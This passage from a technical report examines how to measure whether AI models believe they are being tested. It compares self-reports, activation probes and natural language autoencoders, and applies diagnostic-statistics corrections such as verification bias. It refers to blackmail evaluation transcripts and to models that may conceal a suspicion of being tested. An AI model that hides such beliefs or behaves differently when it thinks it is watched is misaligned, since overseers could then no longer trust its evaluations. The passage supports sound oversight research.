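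Flagging a transcript on any one of 50 descriptions makes even rare errors matter. If errors on different tokens are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag 5% of transcripts in which the belief is absent, and a rate of 0.5% would flag 22%. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%, but that sample is too small to distinguish between such low rates. Two of the 50 Claude Code transcripts were flagged, which suggests that the rate of flagged transcripts is low for ordinary coding but is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

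The same rule can miss a belief that is present only briefly. If the belief shows up in 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one such token. Such misses may be why the NLA flagged a smaller share of blackmail transcripts than the share in which the model openly said it suspected a test. They can't be the whole explanation, because even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore uses the flagged share to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model holds the belief.

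In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

### Which errors the measures share

None of these studies measured how far the errors of the four measures coincide, so the judgements below rest on how each measure works.

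| Pair of measures | Are shared errors likely? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted statement and answer when asked | Yes | A model that conceals the belief will probably do so both times |
| Unprompted statement and probe | Only for false positives | Test-like wording can affect both, but a probe can work when the model is silent |
| Unprompted statement and NLA | Mostly for false positives | As above, and the NLA may pick up the words of the statement |
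| Answer when asked and probe | Mostly for false positives | Test-like wording can affect both, but concealment need not affect the probe |
| Answer when asked and NLA | To some extent | Test-like wording, and the NLA starts as a copy of the model that answers |
| Probe and NLA | Yes | They use the same activations and may both mistake a test-like format for a belief |

Test-like wording appears in most rows because the measures share error that comes through the prompt. Combining them by the method of triads would therefore be risky, since that method requires three measures with unrelated errors.

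Another problem with asking is that a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached while responding. Fraser-Taliente's team think an NLA is less prone to this because it receives the activations from only one token. An NLA can also find information that the model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B about attributes such as the native language of a person who had written an English essay. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight tokens than from the text itself. An NLA may therefore find some of what asking misses, even though it began as a copy of the same model.

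### Rechecking only the disagreements

NLAs take a lot of compute to run. At about 500 tokens per description, 50 descriptions of one transcript take 25,000 tokens. An auditor might therefore run a less compute-intensive probe on every transcript, and use the NLA only where the probe's result conflicts with the model's statements. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts usually advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

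The bias arises because cases where the self-report and the probe agree always count as correct. When the auditor treats the probe as the truth, every disagreement counts as an error by the self-report. Rechecking the disagreements with a third tool can remove some of those errors but not add any, so the estimated sensitivity and specificity can only stay the same or rise.

The table uses the invented self-report and probe from earlier sections to show how large the effect can be. It gives the self-report's estimated sensitivity, then its specificity, when the state is present on 30% of prompts.

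| Method | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.90 |
| Probe treated as the truth | 0.45, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.93 |
| Disagreements settled by a perfect tool | 0.65, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.95 |
| Disagreements settled by tossing a coin | 0.68, 0.94 | 0.74, 0.97 |

Using even a perfect third tool overestimates the self-report's accuracy, because the tool is never applied to prompts on which the self-report and the probe are both wrong. If the two tend to err on the same prompts, there are more such cases and the bias is larger. The coin inflates the estimate even more, although it provides no information.

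Rechecking disagreements can still help researchers understand why two measures differ. Anthropic did this by reading the Mythos 5 interviews in which mood ratings and probes diverged most. Putting the results back into the accuracy figures is a mistake. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, retested the samples on which the panel and the comparison method disagreed but left its accuracy figures unchanged. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, which gives guidance to laboratories, recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" when a test has been compared only with another imperfect one. In the example with independent errors, a researcher would therefore report 45% as the self-report's positive agreement with the probe, not as its sensitivity.

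A composite reference standard avoids the bias from selective rechecking. The auditor applies the probe and the third tool to every transcript and combines their results by a rule fixed in advance, without looking at the self-report. Suppose the third tool, like the probe, has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and all errors are independent. If the state counts as present only when both tools are positive, the self-report's estimated sensitivity is 0.57 and its estimated specificity is 0.85. If one positive is enough, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.89. The second rule does worse on sensitivity because it includes both tools' false positives, and most prompts lack the state. Flagging a transcript when any of 50 NLA descriptions indicates the state is a rule of the second kind. No rule removes errors that the tools share, so a probe and an NLA that both react to exam-style questions would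 make a poor composite.

### Checking mostly flagged transcripts

Another way to save money is to check every transcript in which the model says it believes it is being tested, but only a few of the others. This causes verification bias. In the invented example below, the model states this belief in 100 of 1,000 transcripts. The auditor runs an expensive tool on all 100 and on a random 90 of the other 900.

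| Model's statement | Transcripts | Checked | Belief confirmed | Belief not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices the belief | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Does not voice it | 900 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

The model voiced 80 of about 260 beliefs, a sensitivity of 31%. The total includes about 180 unvoiced beliefs, estimated from the 18 confirmed in the 90 sampled transcripts, each of which represents ten. With the same weighting, specificity is 97% (720 of 740). Counting the checked transcripts without weighting would overstate sensitivity at 82% (80 of 98) and understate specificity at 78% (72 of 92).

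Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. If *p*₊ is the confirmed share of the checked transcripts that voice the belief, and *p*₋ is the confirmed share of the checked transcripts that don't, then

**Se(T) = P(T+)·*p*₊ / [P(T+)·*p*₊ + P(T−)·*p*₋]**

**Sp(T) = P(T−)·(1 − *p*₋) / [P(T−)·(1 − *p*₋) + P(T+)·(1 − *p*₊)]**

The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same self-report, which ones the auditor checks is unrelated to the model's belief. An auditor who picked the 90 most suspicious transcripts would break this assumption. If the choice also depends on a probe, the auditor needs a separate weight for each combination of self-report and probe result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method in this way to three screening tests.

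*Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* used almost the same design. Its researchers screened 290 injured children and planned to follow up all 85 who screened as at risk, but only the first 92 of the others. They then applied Begg and Greenes's correction. Using the first 92 instead of a random sample is sound only if children who enrolled early had the same risk as those who enrolled later.

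The correction depends heavily on a few cases. In the invented example, sampling error in the count of 18 confirmed beliefs is enough to make any sensitivity from about 23% to 41% plausible. The problem is worse when misses are rare. If the auditor had confirmed two beliefs among the 90 transcripts, the corrected sensitivity would be 80%, compared with 89% for one and 100% for none. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reached the same conclusion from simulations with few false negatives. The remedy is to check more of the transcripts in which the model says nothing about a test.

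If an auditor checks every transcript flagged by either the self-report or a probe but assumes that the rest are clean, beliefs that both measures miss will count as absent. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a study of cancer screening with two tests, shows that the size of this bias depends partly on how often both tests miss the same case. Checking the unflagged transcripts with a weaker tool creates a different bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that checks positive results with a superior reference test and negative results with another will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. An auditor who used an NLA on the flagged transcripts and a probe on the rest would risk this.

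The figures of 82% and 31% both treat the expensive tool as correct. If its errors are independent of the self-report's, the weighted counts can go into the earlier correction for an imperfect reference. With *f* as the tool's false positive rate,

Se(T) = (0.08 − 0.10*f*) / (0.26 − *f*)

| False positive rate of the checking tool | Self-report's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 4% | 35% |
| 10% | 44% |
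| 15% | 59% |
| 20% | 100% |

At a false alarm rate of 20%, false alarms would account for every belief the tool found in the silent transcripts. The NLA flagged 4% of the Claude Code transcripts, but those came from ordinary work. Test transcripts contain more of the wording and formats that could cause a false alarm, and nobody has a set of test transcripts in which the model is known not to suspect a test.
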